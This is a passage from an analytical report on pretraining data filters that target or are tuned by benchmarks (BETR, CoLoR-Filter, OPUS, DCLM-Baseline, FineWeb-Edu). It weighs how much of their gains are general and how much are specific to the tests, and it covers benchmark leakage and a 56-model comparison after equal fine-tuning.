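- **Factual knowledge.** The model aimed at Core beats DCLM-Baseline by 4.5 points on TriviaQA but trails it by 0.8 on the four Noncore tests of world knowledge, which include questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In Nemotron-CC it leads by 6.0 and trails by 1.5.
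- **Common sense.** It leads by 2.9 points on PIQA and 2.7 on HellaSwag but trails by 1.6 on the eight Noncore tests of commonsense reasoning. In Nemotron-CC it stays ahead on those eight, by 0.5 points, though its leads on PIQA and HellaSwag are 2.6 and 3.3.

Most of the lead over the quality filter therefore looks specific to the targeted tests. This evidence is rough because points on different benchmarks aren't strictly comparable, "common sense" is a loose label, and the paper reports run-to-run variation only for the Core benchmarks.

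DCLM-Baseline is also an imperfect reference. It is a fairer one than BETR aimed at Noncore, because the team aimed that version with all the Noncore questions it had and set none aside for testing. Its 46.4 is thus partly a score on the very questions that guided the choice of its data. But the Noncore benchmarks come from the evaluation suites of DCLM-Baseline's own makers, who tuned their filter by benchmark results, so DCLM-Baseline probably has some advantage on them too. The unfiltered model has no such advantage. Compared with that model, the one aimed at Core gained 4.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.1 on the Noncore knowledge tests in DCLM-RefinedWeb, and 4.9 and 1.2 in Nemotron-CC. Against the neutral reference there is a general gain in knowledge, then, but it is much smaller than the TriviaQA score would lead anyone to expect. (Comparing a dataset's lead on targeted benchmarks with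 its lead on untargeted ones also gives a simple measure of the gap, which other developers could calculate for their own data.)

### Aiming at one benchmark at a time

The team next aimed BETR at each Core benchmark separately, training models with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens. Some of the results are below, with the score on the targeted benchmark in bold.

| Data aimed at | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | PIQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
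|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | **51.4** | 58.1 | 80.4 | 25.3 | 48.4 |
| SciQ | 51.2 | 57.6 | 80.1 | 24.8 | 47.6 |
| HellaSwag | 40.3 | **61.5** | 82.0 | 15.6 | 28.7 |
| PIQA | 41.8 | 60.5 | **82.6** | 17.3 | 27.0 |
| TriviaQA | 43.7 | 50.4 | 75.1 | **48.8** | 42.2 |
| MMLU | 47.2 | 50.8 | 74.1 | 25.3 | **53.0** |
| All ten Core benchmarks | 49.7 | 59.9 | 81.3 | 40.4 | 48.9 |
| Nothing (no filter) | 39.0 | 56.1 | 78.2 | 33.7 | 27.4 |
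| Nothing (DCLM-Baseline) | 48.1 | 57.0 | 77.7 | 35.7 | 52.8 |

Each model does best, or close to it, on the benchmark that guided its data. The contrast is sharpest between HellaSwag and MMLU. The model aimed at HellaSwag scores 61.5 on HellaSwag and 28.7 on MMLU, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The model aimed at MMLU scores 50.8 on HellaSwag and 53.0 on MMLU, so which of the two looks more capable depends on the test.

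Targeting a single benchmark can also make the model much worse on others than training on unfiltered data would. Targeting MMLU lowers the HellaSwag score by 5.3 points relative to the unfiltered model. Targeting HellaSwag cuts the share of TriviaQA's factual questions answered correctly from 33.7% to 15.6%. The HellaSwag-targeted model also does poorly on MMLU, but the unfiltered model was near chance there too. For five of the ten targets, the average over all the Core benchmarks was below the unfiltered model's 56.0.

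Selecting data to match a benchmark also doesn't always raise the score on that benchmark much. DCLM-Baseline, which uses an ordinary quality filter and doesn't target MMLU, scored 52.8 on it, while the model aimed at MMLU scored 53.0. That difference is too small to count as a measurable gain, because MMLU scores vary between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The MMLU-targeted model also scored 6.2 points lower on HellaSwag.

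The table also shows how much a benchmark gains when the data is aimed at a closely related test instead. Aiming at ARC-Challenge raised its score by 12.4 points over no filter. Aiming at SciQ, a different set of school science questions, raised the ARC-Challenge score by 12.2, so nearly all of the improvement seems to be general, at least within school science. HellaSwag gained 5.4 points from aiming at HellaSwag itself and 4.4 from aiming at PIQA. The share was much lower for TriviaQA, which gained 15.1 points from aiming at TriviaQA and 8.1 from aiming at WebQuestions, the other test of factual recall.

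These comparisons probably overstate the method's benefits somewhat. ARC and SciQ share a subject and a style as well as an ability, so a better fit to school science quizzes would look like a general gain. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that benchmark-targeted selection mostly teaches the quirks of one test. It is better described as making the model more suited to a group of similar tests and less suited to others.

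Aiming the data at all ten benchmarks together removes most of the conflict between them. The combined version ranked between first and fourth on every Core benchmark, and its average of 62.3 was the best in the experiment. A developer who looked only at those ten scores would see an all-round improvement and no trade-off.

### Test questions in the data are not the explanation

Pages that copy a benchmark question are among the most similar to it, so BETR might work simply by selecting leaked test questions. The team ran two checks for this at the same 140-billion-token scale.

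In one check, they aimed BETR at the benchmarks' test questions instead of the training questions. If the method worked by finding pages that contain particular test items, this should have raised the scores sharply, but the Core average was 62.4, compared with 62.3 for the training questions. In the other check, they skipped decontamination, and the average was 62.5. Both differences are within the variation between runs. BETR's gain over no filter at this scale is 6.3 points, so leaked text of the kind that decontamination removes can account for very little of it.

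Semantic duplicates are harder to rule out. When decontaminating, the team looked only for shared runs of 8 to 13 words, and they didn't decontaminate Nemotron-CC at all, because a language model had already rephrased much of it. The comparison of training and test questions is also weaker evidence here, because a classifier that recognises quiz-like text in general would collect reworded versions of both sets, whichever one the team aimed at. But even the top-ranked documents typically had a similarity of only about 0.5 to their closest benchmark question, on a scale where 1 means identical vectors, and close paraphrases would presumably score much higher. Duplicates may account for some of the gain, but they are unlikely to account for most of it.

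Unfortunately, the first check also shows that keeping the test questions separate, as Apple's researchers did in their main experiments, made no difference. Aiming at the training questions raised the test score as much as aiming at the test questions did. Both sets come from the same makers, cover the same subjects and have the same style, so data that suits one suits the other. In the last section's worked example, new questions from the same benchmark exposed only a small part of the missing improvement. Here, too, the shortfall appeared only when the team used different benchmarks.

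### The case for targeting

Apple's researchers recommend BETR as a way to build better models, provided that developers choose the target benchmarks well, and they have some evidence for this.

Their main evidence is the version aimed at the 39 Noncore benchmarks, which they scored on Core without using any Core questions as targets. It reached 65.0 in DCLM-RefinedWeb and 66.6 in Nemotron-CC, against 64.8 and 65.9 for DCLM-Baseline. The first lead is within the noise, but the second probably isn't. The advantage is clearer in compute, with multipliers over no filter of 3.1 and 3.0, compared with 2.6 and 1.9 for DCLM-Baseline. It seems that a broad enough set of targets can match or beat a hand-refined filter on tests that supplied none of the targets. Core still had some influence, because the team had chosen BETR's settings, such as the rule for scoring documents, by their effect on the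 Core average.

Gains on Core appear to depend on targeting many benchmarks. When the team targeted one, two or five of the Noncore benchmarks, Core scores barely moved. They then rose steadily as the number grew to ten, 20 and 39, in both random orders the team tried. But even with all 39 as targets, the larger DCLM-RefinedWeb model scored below the one trained on unfiltered data on HellaSwag (58.3 against 60.5) and PIQA (79.4 against 80.7).

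The team also aimed BETR at text that people tend to consider high-quality. At the smaller scale, the Core average was 56.0 without a filter, 55.9 when BETR was aimed at English Wikipedia, 52.6 at arXiv's scientific papers, and 52.3 at the code on GitHub. Aiming at the chat data and simple explanations that DCLM-Baseline uses as its good examples gave 60.2, and aiming at a collection of school mathematics problems gave 60.4, close to the 60.9 from the Noncore benchmarks. Surprisingly, mathematics problems helped a lot with trivia and common sense, while Wikipedia helped very little. This may be because the successful targets are all made of questions and answers, as the benchmarks are. If so, part of the advantage of diverse benchmarks over "good" text would come from their format, but the team didn't test this.

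Their other argument is that larger models need less filtering. When they varied the share of Nemotron-CC tokens that BETR kept, the best share grew with training compute *C*, roughly as 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25 per cent, with *C* in floating-point operations. Small models did best on the top 3% of tokens. The best share was 10% at around 10²² operations and, by the fitted curves, would be 30% beyond 10²³. If document scores are normally distributed, the average document is 2.3 standard deviations above the pool's mean in the top 3% and 1.2 above it in the top 30%, so large models would need only about half the selection pressure. The team suggests that lighter filtering and diverse targets could together remove the trade-off between specialised and general models.

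That would be good news, but the evidence for it is thin. The 30% figure is an extrapolation beyond the largest models in that experiment. In DCLM-RefinedWeb, the best share of data to keep grew more slowly, and the prediction for 10²³ operations was still 10%. When model size was fixed at 6.6 billion parameters instead of growing with compute, the curves showed no move from 10% to 30% below 10²⁴ operations. More importantly, the best share was judged on the Core benchmarks, which were also the targets, and nobody measured how the Noncore shortfall changes as the filter loosens.

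Developers may choose lighter filters anyway, because strict ones leave too little data. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC is only 630 billion tokens, while developers train production models on 15 trillion or more.

Finally, the team argues that explicit targeting only speeds up what other developers already do by trial and error, so BETR shows where that process ends. This is plausible as an account of incentives but weaker as evidence about current filters, since DCLM-Baseline came out of such a process and did well on the Noncore benchmarks. The overlap between the documents selected by each method doesn't settle the matter either. DCLM-Baseline and BETR aimed at Noncore shared only 32% of their top documents yet produced models with almost the same averages, while the two versions of BETR shared 47% and produced models with different averages. The methods aren't converging on a single set of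 documents that is good for a wide range of tests.

The paper also notes that all the text was English, with no code, and that the team trained only base models. They didn't check whether the differences survive post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. This could matter a lot for applying the results to finished products. Post-training includes a lot of practice at answering questions, which might reduce some of the differences in how well models handle a test's format, but it couldn't as easily restore facts that the filter removed.

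### Other methods that aim at benchmarks

The idea predates Apple's work. In *CoLoR-Filter* (2024), Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues took a small language model trained on web text and trained a copy of it further on questions and correct answers from the training sets of eight benchmarks. They then ran both models on a large pool of web text and kept the passages whose probability rose most from the original to the copy. At their strictest setting, they kept one passage in 64. A model with 1.2 billion parameters needed one eleventh as many tokens of this text as of randomly chosen text to reach the same average score on the eight benchmarks.

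Brandfonbrener and colleagues did test six untargeted tasks, and concluded that their data wasn't overfitted to the eight targeted ones. A model trained on 2.5 billion selected tokens did better than one trained on 25 billion random tokens on three of the six tasks and worse on the other three. Matching ten times as much data is a respectable result, but the biggest gains came on tests that neither model could really do. For example, the score for classifying film reviews as positive or negative rose from 46.8% to 55.8%, when guessing would give about 50%. The selected data did slightly worse on the two common-sense tests with more than two options. Without a comparison at equal numbers of tokens, it is hard to say how much of the gain was general.

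*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), from ByteDance and two American universities, also targets benchmarks explicitly, but it compares texts by the neurons they activate in an existing language model instead of by embeddings. For each text, the method records the roughly 0.3% of neurons that respond most strongly at each layer. It then ranks documents by how much their neurons overlap with those recorded for benchmark questions. The researchers trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens selected this way. The average score over six benchmarks was 49.8%, compared with 48.8% for BETR and 44.9% for random data.

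The researchers trained a separate model for each of the six benchmarks, using data selected for that benchmark, and the 49.8% is the average of each model's score on its own benchmark. When they trained one model for all six, the new method's average fell to 48.5% and BETR's fell to 44.4%, slightly below random data. This seems to contradict Apple's results, in which targeting ten benchmarks together worked best. The most likely reason is that Apple's team trained one classifier on the questions from all ten, whereas the ByteDance team chose a sixth of the data for each benchmark and combined the selections without removing duplicates. The ByteDance team's models and data pool were also much smaller.

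All six benchmarks in that study were targets, so it doesn't show whether the gains carry over to anything else, and Apple's single-benchmark results give reason to expect losses there. The gains don't seem to fade with scale. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* reports that the method's advantage over random data on HellaSwag was 9.0 points for the small models and 8.4 for a model of 7 billion parameters.

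In *OPUS*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used benchmarks to select data during training. Several of them work on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. They first collected 30 million tokens of web text from the documents most similar to benchmark validation questions. At each training step, they estimated how much an update on each text in a batch of candidates would improve the model's predictions on this collection. They then trained on a selection that favoured the most helpful candidates, with some randomness to preserve variety.

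*OPUS* comes closer than BETR to training against the test. The benchmark helps determine every update, based on what the model hasn't yet learned, whereas in BETR it stops influencing the data before training begins. The benchmark questions still never enter the training data.

The main result is an average gain of 2.2 points over random data on ten targeted benchmarks, but the details vary between set-ups. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, the average rose from 40.3% to 41.8%, and almost four fifths of that rise came from a single benchmark with two options per question, on which both models scored below chance. For a smaller model with a different optimiser, the gain was 2.1 points and was spread over most of the tests. Wang and colleagues also ran an evaluation on six benchmarks that were not used to choose the benchmark-like text, including school reading exams and a test of choosing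 the right ending for a story. The ByteDance study has no such evaluation, and without one a developer can't tell whether a model is better in general or only on the targeted benchmarks.

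## Quality filters tuned by benchmark results

Few developers design a filter to target named benchmarks as openly as Apple's BETR team did. More often, they train several quality classifiers, each on different examples of good text, and pretrain a separate model on the pages each classifier ranks highest. They then adopt the classifier whose model scores best on benchmarks. Even if that classifier was never trained on benchmark questions, its selection still depends on benchmark scores. Over a few years, these scores have led developers to shift their examples of good text from encyclopaedias and popular web pages towards questions with answers.

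### From good prose to good answers

For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise pages like those that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and used it to discard about 98.7% of its Common Crawl documents. Gao (2021) tested whether such strict filtering helped in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*. He imitated OpenAI's filter at six settings, which discarded between 41% and 93% of documents, and trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on 40 GB of text from each setting. As the filter got stricter, average accuracy on 13 benchmarks rose at first, then fell.

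Gao attributed the fall to Goodhart's law. He argued that, past some point, the classifier was keeping pages that superficially resembled its good examples, whether or not they were good. To check, he measured how much of each training set resembled books and how much resembled the abstracts of medical papers. Junk resembles neither, so a filter that recognised quality in general should have raised both shares. Instead, the share of book-like text held steady until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The medical share dropped sooner, and accuracy on related benchmarks fell a little later.

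In Gao's experiment, the classifier's score was the proxy and benchmark accuracy was the goal. The obvious fix is to choose the classifier by benchmark accuracy, and the classifier for DCLM-Baseline was chosen this way in 2024. This protects against the fall in accuracy that Gao saw, since nobody would adopt a classifier that lowered benchmark accuracy. But it also makes benchmark accuracy a proxy, and leaves no separate measure to check it against.

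The DCLM-Baseline team trained a fastText classifier on each of several sets of good examples, with ordinary web text as the bad examples. For each classifier, they then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the pages it ranked highest. The averages below cover 22 benchmarks and a suite of 53 that includes those 22. Both averages are scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score, while the MMLU column gives plain accuracy.

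| Examples of good text | Share of pages kept | 22 benchmarks | All 53 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and Reddit ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 21.4 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, books and upvoted web pages (like GPT-3) | 10% | 37.5 | 20.0 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 19.1 | 27.0 |
| Upvoted web pages | 10% | 34.7 | 18.7 | 25.0 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and Reddit ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 21.5 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and Reddit ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 20.3 | 24.2 |

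OpenHermes 2.5 is a collection of instructions and answers, mostly written by language models. ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five") is the Reddit forum of simple explanations that Olmo 3's developers also used. Together they scored 3.5 points higher than the GPT-3 mixture on the 22 benchmarks. Filtering with this combination and keeping 10% of pages produced DCLM-Baseline.

On all 53 benchmarks, the lead over the GPT-3 mixture was only 1.4 points. If the average weights every benchmark equally, the 31 benchmarks outside the smaller suite contributed nothing to that lead, because a 3.5-point lead on the other 22 adds up to 77 points, slightly more than the total of 74.2 for all 53. The same calculation for the other two sets of examples leaves an average lead of less than 0.2 points on those 31. An innocent explanation is that a model this size is probably close to guessing on many of the 31, where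 no filter could show a gain. DCLM-Baseline's makers had picked the 22 because they give a stable signal even for small models.

This is very mild selection by the standards of the earlier calculation, because a choice among six options passes less than three bits of information from the benchmarks to the data. But the six options differ enormously in how much they resemble a test, and the classifier applied the developers' choice to billions of documents.

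### Why strict filters move away from their own examples

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Béthune and colleagues (2026) tested and rejected the natural explanation for such a result, which is that the winning examples are good text and the filter finds more text like them. The study comes from Apple and the University of Oxford, and first appeared in October 2025 as *The Data-Quality Illusion*.

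They filtered a large pool of web text with several classifiers, each trained on a different set of good examples. The sets included OpenHermes with ELI5, OpenOrca (another instruction collection), KnowledgePile (a collection of knowledge-rich pages), mathematical web pages, and the questions from ARC-Easy, the easier half of the ARC science questions. For each classifier, they trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of the pool, always with enough text to avoid repetition.

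Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter got stricter, but with the mathematical pages it dipped at the strictest settings, presumably because the filter had become too specialised. The ARC-Easy questions themselves worked best as positive examples for the filter.

The team also measured how well each model predicted the good examples that had guided its filter. If stricter filtering brings the data closer to those examples, the prediction loss (lower is better) should keep falling. For every set of examples except ARC-Easy, it fell and then rose again. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool, even as their ARC-Easy accuracy went up.

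The reason lies in what a classifier of this kind computes. If it is as accurate as possible, its score for a document *x* is

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_good(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of such a document among the good examples and on the web. Ranking by this score is the same as ranking by the ratio r(x) = p_good(x)/p_web(x). Suppose that encyclopaedic summaries make up four in a thousand of the good examples and two in a thousand web pages, while worked exam answers make up one in a thousand good examples and one in a hundred thousand web pages. The ratios are 2 and 100. The exam answers rank far higher, although the summaries are four times as typical of what the filter was supposed to imitate.

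A filter that keeps only documents with r(x) above some threshold therefore in effect filters the good examples too. The selected data has the distribution of the good examples after removing those below the threshold and weighting the rest by 1/r(x). As the threshold rises, more of the kinds of text in the good set disappear from the training data, and a model trained on it gets worse at predicting them.

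Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing KnowledgePile into ten bands by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily improved predictions on the top bands and made them sharply worse on the bottom ones, and averaging the ten gives the U shape. The top bands were also closest to ARC-Easy in an embedding space. Further training on the top band alone improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's ARC-Easy score, while the same amount of training on all of KnowledgePile didn't.

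A comparison with importance sampling supports the same conclusion. Importance sampling tries to reproduce the distribution of the good examples directly, without dividing by p_web. With OpenOrca as the good set, it produced models that predicted OpenOrca better but scored worse on the benchmark.

The paper reports that data chosen by a filter can beat the good examples used to build the filter, even when there are enough of those examples to train on (53.8% accuracy against 50.1%). The good examples were the 20% of the web pool most similar to OpenOrca, and the winning data was the 1% of the pool most similar to those examples. This mostly compares a strict filter with a loose one, and earlier runs had already shown that stricter filtering led to higher scores, so the result supports the claim less than it seems to.

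### Better text or closer to the test

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering "should only be seen as a way to better align with downstream evaluations". That would make much of the gain specific to those evaluations. But they also offer a more favourable explanation, which the revised title puts first, that the filter works mainly by removing bad text. The web pool contains a lot of noise, and the good examples that resemble it are probably the worst ones, so a rule that favours distance from the pool will tend to avoid noise. A model trained on fewer garbled pages should be better at nearly everything, so that gain would be general.

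Their evidence isn't enough to decide between the two, partly because most of it relies on a single benchmark of school science, but one experiment helps. The team proposed that if one body of text is better than another, a model trained on the better text should predict even the worse text more accurately than a model trained on the worse text. This can happen because clean text is easier to learn from. It mostly happened when they made bad text by scrambling the word order in some documents. When they sorted web pages by classifier score, the pattern didn't hold. Models trained on the middle bands predicted the bottom 30% more accurately than models trained on the bottom 30%, as expected, but they also predicted the top 5% more accurately than models trained on the top 5%.

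This suggests a division of labour. Discarding the bottom of the ranking removes text that is bad to learn from, which is a real improvement. Narrowing the selection to the very top seems to give less useful text for language modelling in general, perhaps because it lacks variety, and yet the ARC-Easy scores kept rising. If that is right, light filtering buys mostly general gain and the strictest filtering buys more and more of the specific kind. The team itself recommends using classifiers to remove bad data at scale instead of "carving out a tiny 'golden' subset". (They also looked for the pattern in Apple's BETR results, where larger models did best with looser filters, and found no clear trend.)

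Tests of different abilities can also help tell the explanations apart. Removing junk should improve scores on almost all of them, while fitting the data to exam-like tests should improve some scores and lower others. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on four English datasets, using 119 billion tokens from each. The first, FineWeb, is a web corpus cleaned mostly by simple rules, and the second, FineWeb-Edu, is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. The third was selected from FineWeb by the paper's own filter, whose examples of good text include exam questions, chats and instructions. The fourth, DCLM-Baseline, comes from a different pool.

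| Benchmark | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-Baseline | Messmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 58.8 | 69.7 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 30.1 | 38.5 | 35.3 | 35.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 35.6 | 41.8 | 38.4 | 38.6 |
| MMLU | 30.3 | 34.7 | 31.6 | 34.0 |
| TriviaQA | 3.7 | 3.2 | 12.4 | 8.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 38.5 | 37.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| WinoGrande | 55.5 | 56.6 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| HellaSwag | 59.3 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 60.4 |
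| PIQA | 76.2 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| Average | 43.1 | 45.9 | 46.0 | 46.0 |

The three classifiers have almost exactly the same average score but differ on individual benchmarks. FineWeb-Edu gains 10.9 points on ARC-Easy and loses 2.3 on HellaSwag. DCLM-Baseline scores 5 points lower than FineWeb-Edu on ARC-Easy and 9 points higher on TriviaQA. A developer choosing by the average would see three equally good datasets, but one choosing by ARC-Easy would see a different clear winner from one choosing by TriviaQA.

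All three filters raised each of the three school science scores by at least 2.8 points, but none raised the score on PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge. If the gains came only from removing junk, PIQA should have improved too, which suggests that the filters did more than remove junk. The science gains may still be real, since a model trained on more science should know more of it.

Models trained on DCLM-Baseline scored higher than models trained on unfiltered text on Apple's 39 Noncore benchmarks. This is still the best evidence that the filter brings a broad gain, although the benchmarks weren't wholly independent of it.

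Much of the pattern across benchmarks follows from word counts. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) calculated how surprising each benchmark's words would be to someone who knew only how often each word occurs in a corpus. The formula is −Σ Q(w) log P(w), where Q(w) is the frequency of word w in the benchmark and P(w) is its frequency in the corpus. They trained 3.4-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and C4, an older and less well-regarded web corpus. On all eight benchmarks they plotted, accuracy was higher when the benchmark's words were less surprising given the training corpus. C4 beat both newer corpora on HellaSwag and PIQA.

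Kim and colleagues filtered DCLM-Baseline further, by closeness to the vocabulary of seven benchmarks. Accuracy on those seven rose at every step, while the average on four others showed no trend. The pool had already been through a quality filter, so the further filtering had little junk left to remove and instead selected for fit to the benchmarks. Still, word counts can't distinguish general gains from benchmark-specific ones, because a corpus that uses the word "photosynthesis" more often will probably also teach more about photosynthesis.

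Quality classifiers respond to a page's style as well as its subject. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose more. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the rewritten pages passed a cut-off of 3 after scoring 2 or less in their original form.

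The researchers attribute part of this to the language model whose ratings trained the classifier. On 100 pages, human raters using the same instructions gave scores that averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. But the researchers had picked those pages from the ones whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. A clear rewrite may also be somewhat better teaching material than a messy original, in which case part of the higher score is deserved.

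A team at the French research institute Inria built a filter for good writing in general for Gaperon, a family of French-English models with up to 24 billion parameters. They had a language model grade 500,000 pages for accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness, and trained a classifier on the grades. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) report in *GAPERON* that the resulting models tended to write better continuations of a text than comparable models, as rated by a language model, but scored lower than most of them on benchmarks, especially HellaSwag and MMLU.

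The rival models differed in training budget, code and later training stages as well as in their filters, so this comparison can't show whether the team lost performance by not tuning its filter to tests. The team found no such loss in its one controlled trial, which trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens from each of four datasets. The top 10% of pages by the team's own classifier did about as well as FineWeb-Edu on an average of five benchmarks. The team went on to use both its own selection and FineWeb-Edu.

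### Leaked questions near the top of the ranking

A classifier that gives high scores to short questions with clear answers will also score a web page highly if it has copied a benchmark. To measure this, Godey and colleagues mixed 35 test questions into 99,965 ordinary web documents and had four classifiers rank all 100,000. Fifteen of the questions came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K and ten from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Each question was a separate document that included the answer and any multiple-choice options.

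DCLM-Baseline's classifier placed all 25 of the MMLU and GSM8K questions in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked benchmark questions high, but less consistently. Gaperon's own classifier gave them no significant boost. The team describes a pattern in which the classifiers that made training most efficient also ranked test questions highest. The fourth classifier, which the Allen Institute for AI had used for the first OLMo models, fits this pattern.

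The differences make sense given how the developers trained each classifier. DCLM-Baseline's good examples are questions with answers. FineWeb-Edu's ratings were based on how useful material is for teaching in schools, a description that fits an exam question with a worked solution well. Gaperon's criteria include nothing about teaching or questions.

If a filter keeps the top 5% of documents and a leaked question is among them, the question becomes 20 times as common in the data. Suppose a developer needs one trillion training tokens from a pool of 20 trillion. Any given page has a 5% chance of being selected without a filter, but a page with a leaked question is certain to be selected if the filter ranks it in the top 5%. A 20-fold increase is the most such a filter can produce, and the increase may be smaller for real leaks, because the planted questions stood alone, while a copied question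 often sits on a page full of menus, comments and other material.

The team suspects that this happened with OLMo 2, whose developers used web data filtered by DCLM-Baseline's classifier. They searched for MMLU questions in the training data and found 24% of them word for word, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. They found a substantial part of MMLU's electrical engineering section on a single website for engineering students. The count is an estimate, since a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" will match many pages unrelated to MMLU, and the search misses copies with slightly different formatting. The two models' training data also differs in ways other than the filter.

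It is even less clear that the leaks raised OLMo 2's scores. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 6.2 points higher on the MMLU questions found in its training data than on the others. On the same questions, the gap was 8.4 points for Llama 3.1, 5.4 for Mistral 7B, and 6.2 for an early 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. If the filter had given OLMo 2 an unusual advantage, its gap should be larger than the other models' gaps, and it isn't. Either the questions leaked into all four models' training data or they are easier than the rest.

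Benchmark data leaked from the web also makes up a small share of training data compared with what it can take to raise scores late in training. When the Inria team deliberately added benchmark test sets to the last stage of Gaperon's training, the test sets had to make up 16% of the data before the 8-billion-parameter model matched the average score of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. Surprisingly, the model's score on a healthcare exam that the team had left out also rose by up to 17 points, so it learned something beyond the answers.

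Messmer and colleagues tested more directly how much leaks contribute to a filter's gains. Their filter should be especially prone to selecting leaked text, because the examples of good text used to train it include MMLU questions. They removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with an evaluation benchmark from both the filtered data and ordinary FineWeb, then retrained a model on each. In English, this removed 0.19% of the filtered documents and 0.16% of the ordinary ones.

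Most scores changed little. Averaged over the nine benchmarks in the table above, the filtered model's lead over FineWeb shrank from 2.9 points to 2.3. In French, the filtered model did about equally well with and without the suspect documents.

Two of the English benchmarks are less reassuring, because the filtered model's lead over the FineWeb model shrank. On MMLU, the lead fell from 3.7 points to 1.7, as the filtered model dropped from 34.0% to 32.2% and the FineWeb model barely moved. On TriviaQA, the lead fell from 4.5 points to 1.3, and the filtered model dropped from 8.2% to 3.8%. The MMLU change could be noise, and nobody has repeated the runs to check. If these runs vary as much as Apple's did, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the change in the lead would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, because it is calculated from four runs.

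The near-equal deletion rates are consistent with the planted-question experiment if most suspect documents are pages that happen to share a quotation or stock phrase with a benchmark, rather than leaked questions. A filter that keeps the top 10% could make leaked questions ten times as common, yet the share of suspect documents rose by less than a fifth. If one suspect document in fifty were a real leak, a tenfold increase in leaks, with the rest unchanged, would raise that share from 0.16% to 0.19%, the rise that Messmer and colleagues found.

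Their test therefore shows that word-for-word copies of leaked questions explain only a minor part of the filter's average gain, but it doesn't rule out that the filter strongly concentrates such questions. The test would also miss reworded questions, which a classifier that rewards the form of a question would promote as readily as exact copies.

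## Do newer models know more or fit the tests better? A comparison of 56 models

Most of the experiments so far used models that researchers trained to compare datasets. Released models are harder to compare because they differ in many ways at once and few developers publish their training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained 56 released base models on the same practice data for a test before scoring them, and the newer models' large advantage over older ones almost disappeared.

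### The lead at equal compute

The models had 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and the latest dated from mid-2024. The team separated old models from new ones at November 2023 because around then developers began to report practices that could raise benchmark scores. The makers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo added instruction data (requests or questions with good answers) to their pretraining text. The makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining data to resemble question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixes for Gemma and Llama 3 through extensive trials scored on benchmarks, which is benchmark-targeted selection.

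A newer model may score higher only because its developer spent more compute on it. To allow for this, the team fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε,

where A is accuracy and C is pretraining compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The constant r is the score from guessing, c_e is the point on the log-compute scale at which models start to beat guessing, α is how fast accuracy rises after that, and ε is noise. N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

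The lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Both figures were statistically significant when each model family was treated as one group, since models from the same developer aren't independent. Moving the dividing line to September 2023 or January 2024 didn't change the findings.

### The same practice for every model

The team then fine-tuned all 56 models, training each one a little further on a small, specific dataset. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples (200 million tokens). They trained each model on the data for three passes, then tested it again.

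After that, the newer and older models differed by half a point on both benchmarks, and neither difference was significant. The older models had gained far more from the practice, and some that had been guessing improved by double digits. The newer ones gained little, as expected if they had already had plenty of practice in pretraining.

The adjustment also changed comparisons between individual developers. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 at equal compute, and the Pythia models, trained on a collection that probably contains few test-like questions, did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed much the same curve. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking of 56, and one moved 21. The team also repeated the analysis to compare models trained mainly on English with models trained on English and Chinese. The bilingual models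 led by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, but this lead also became insignificant after fine-tuning.

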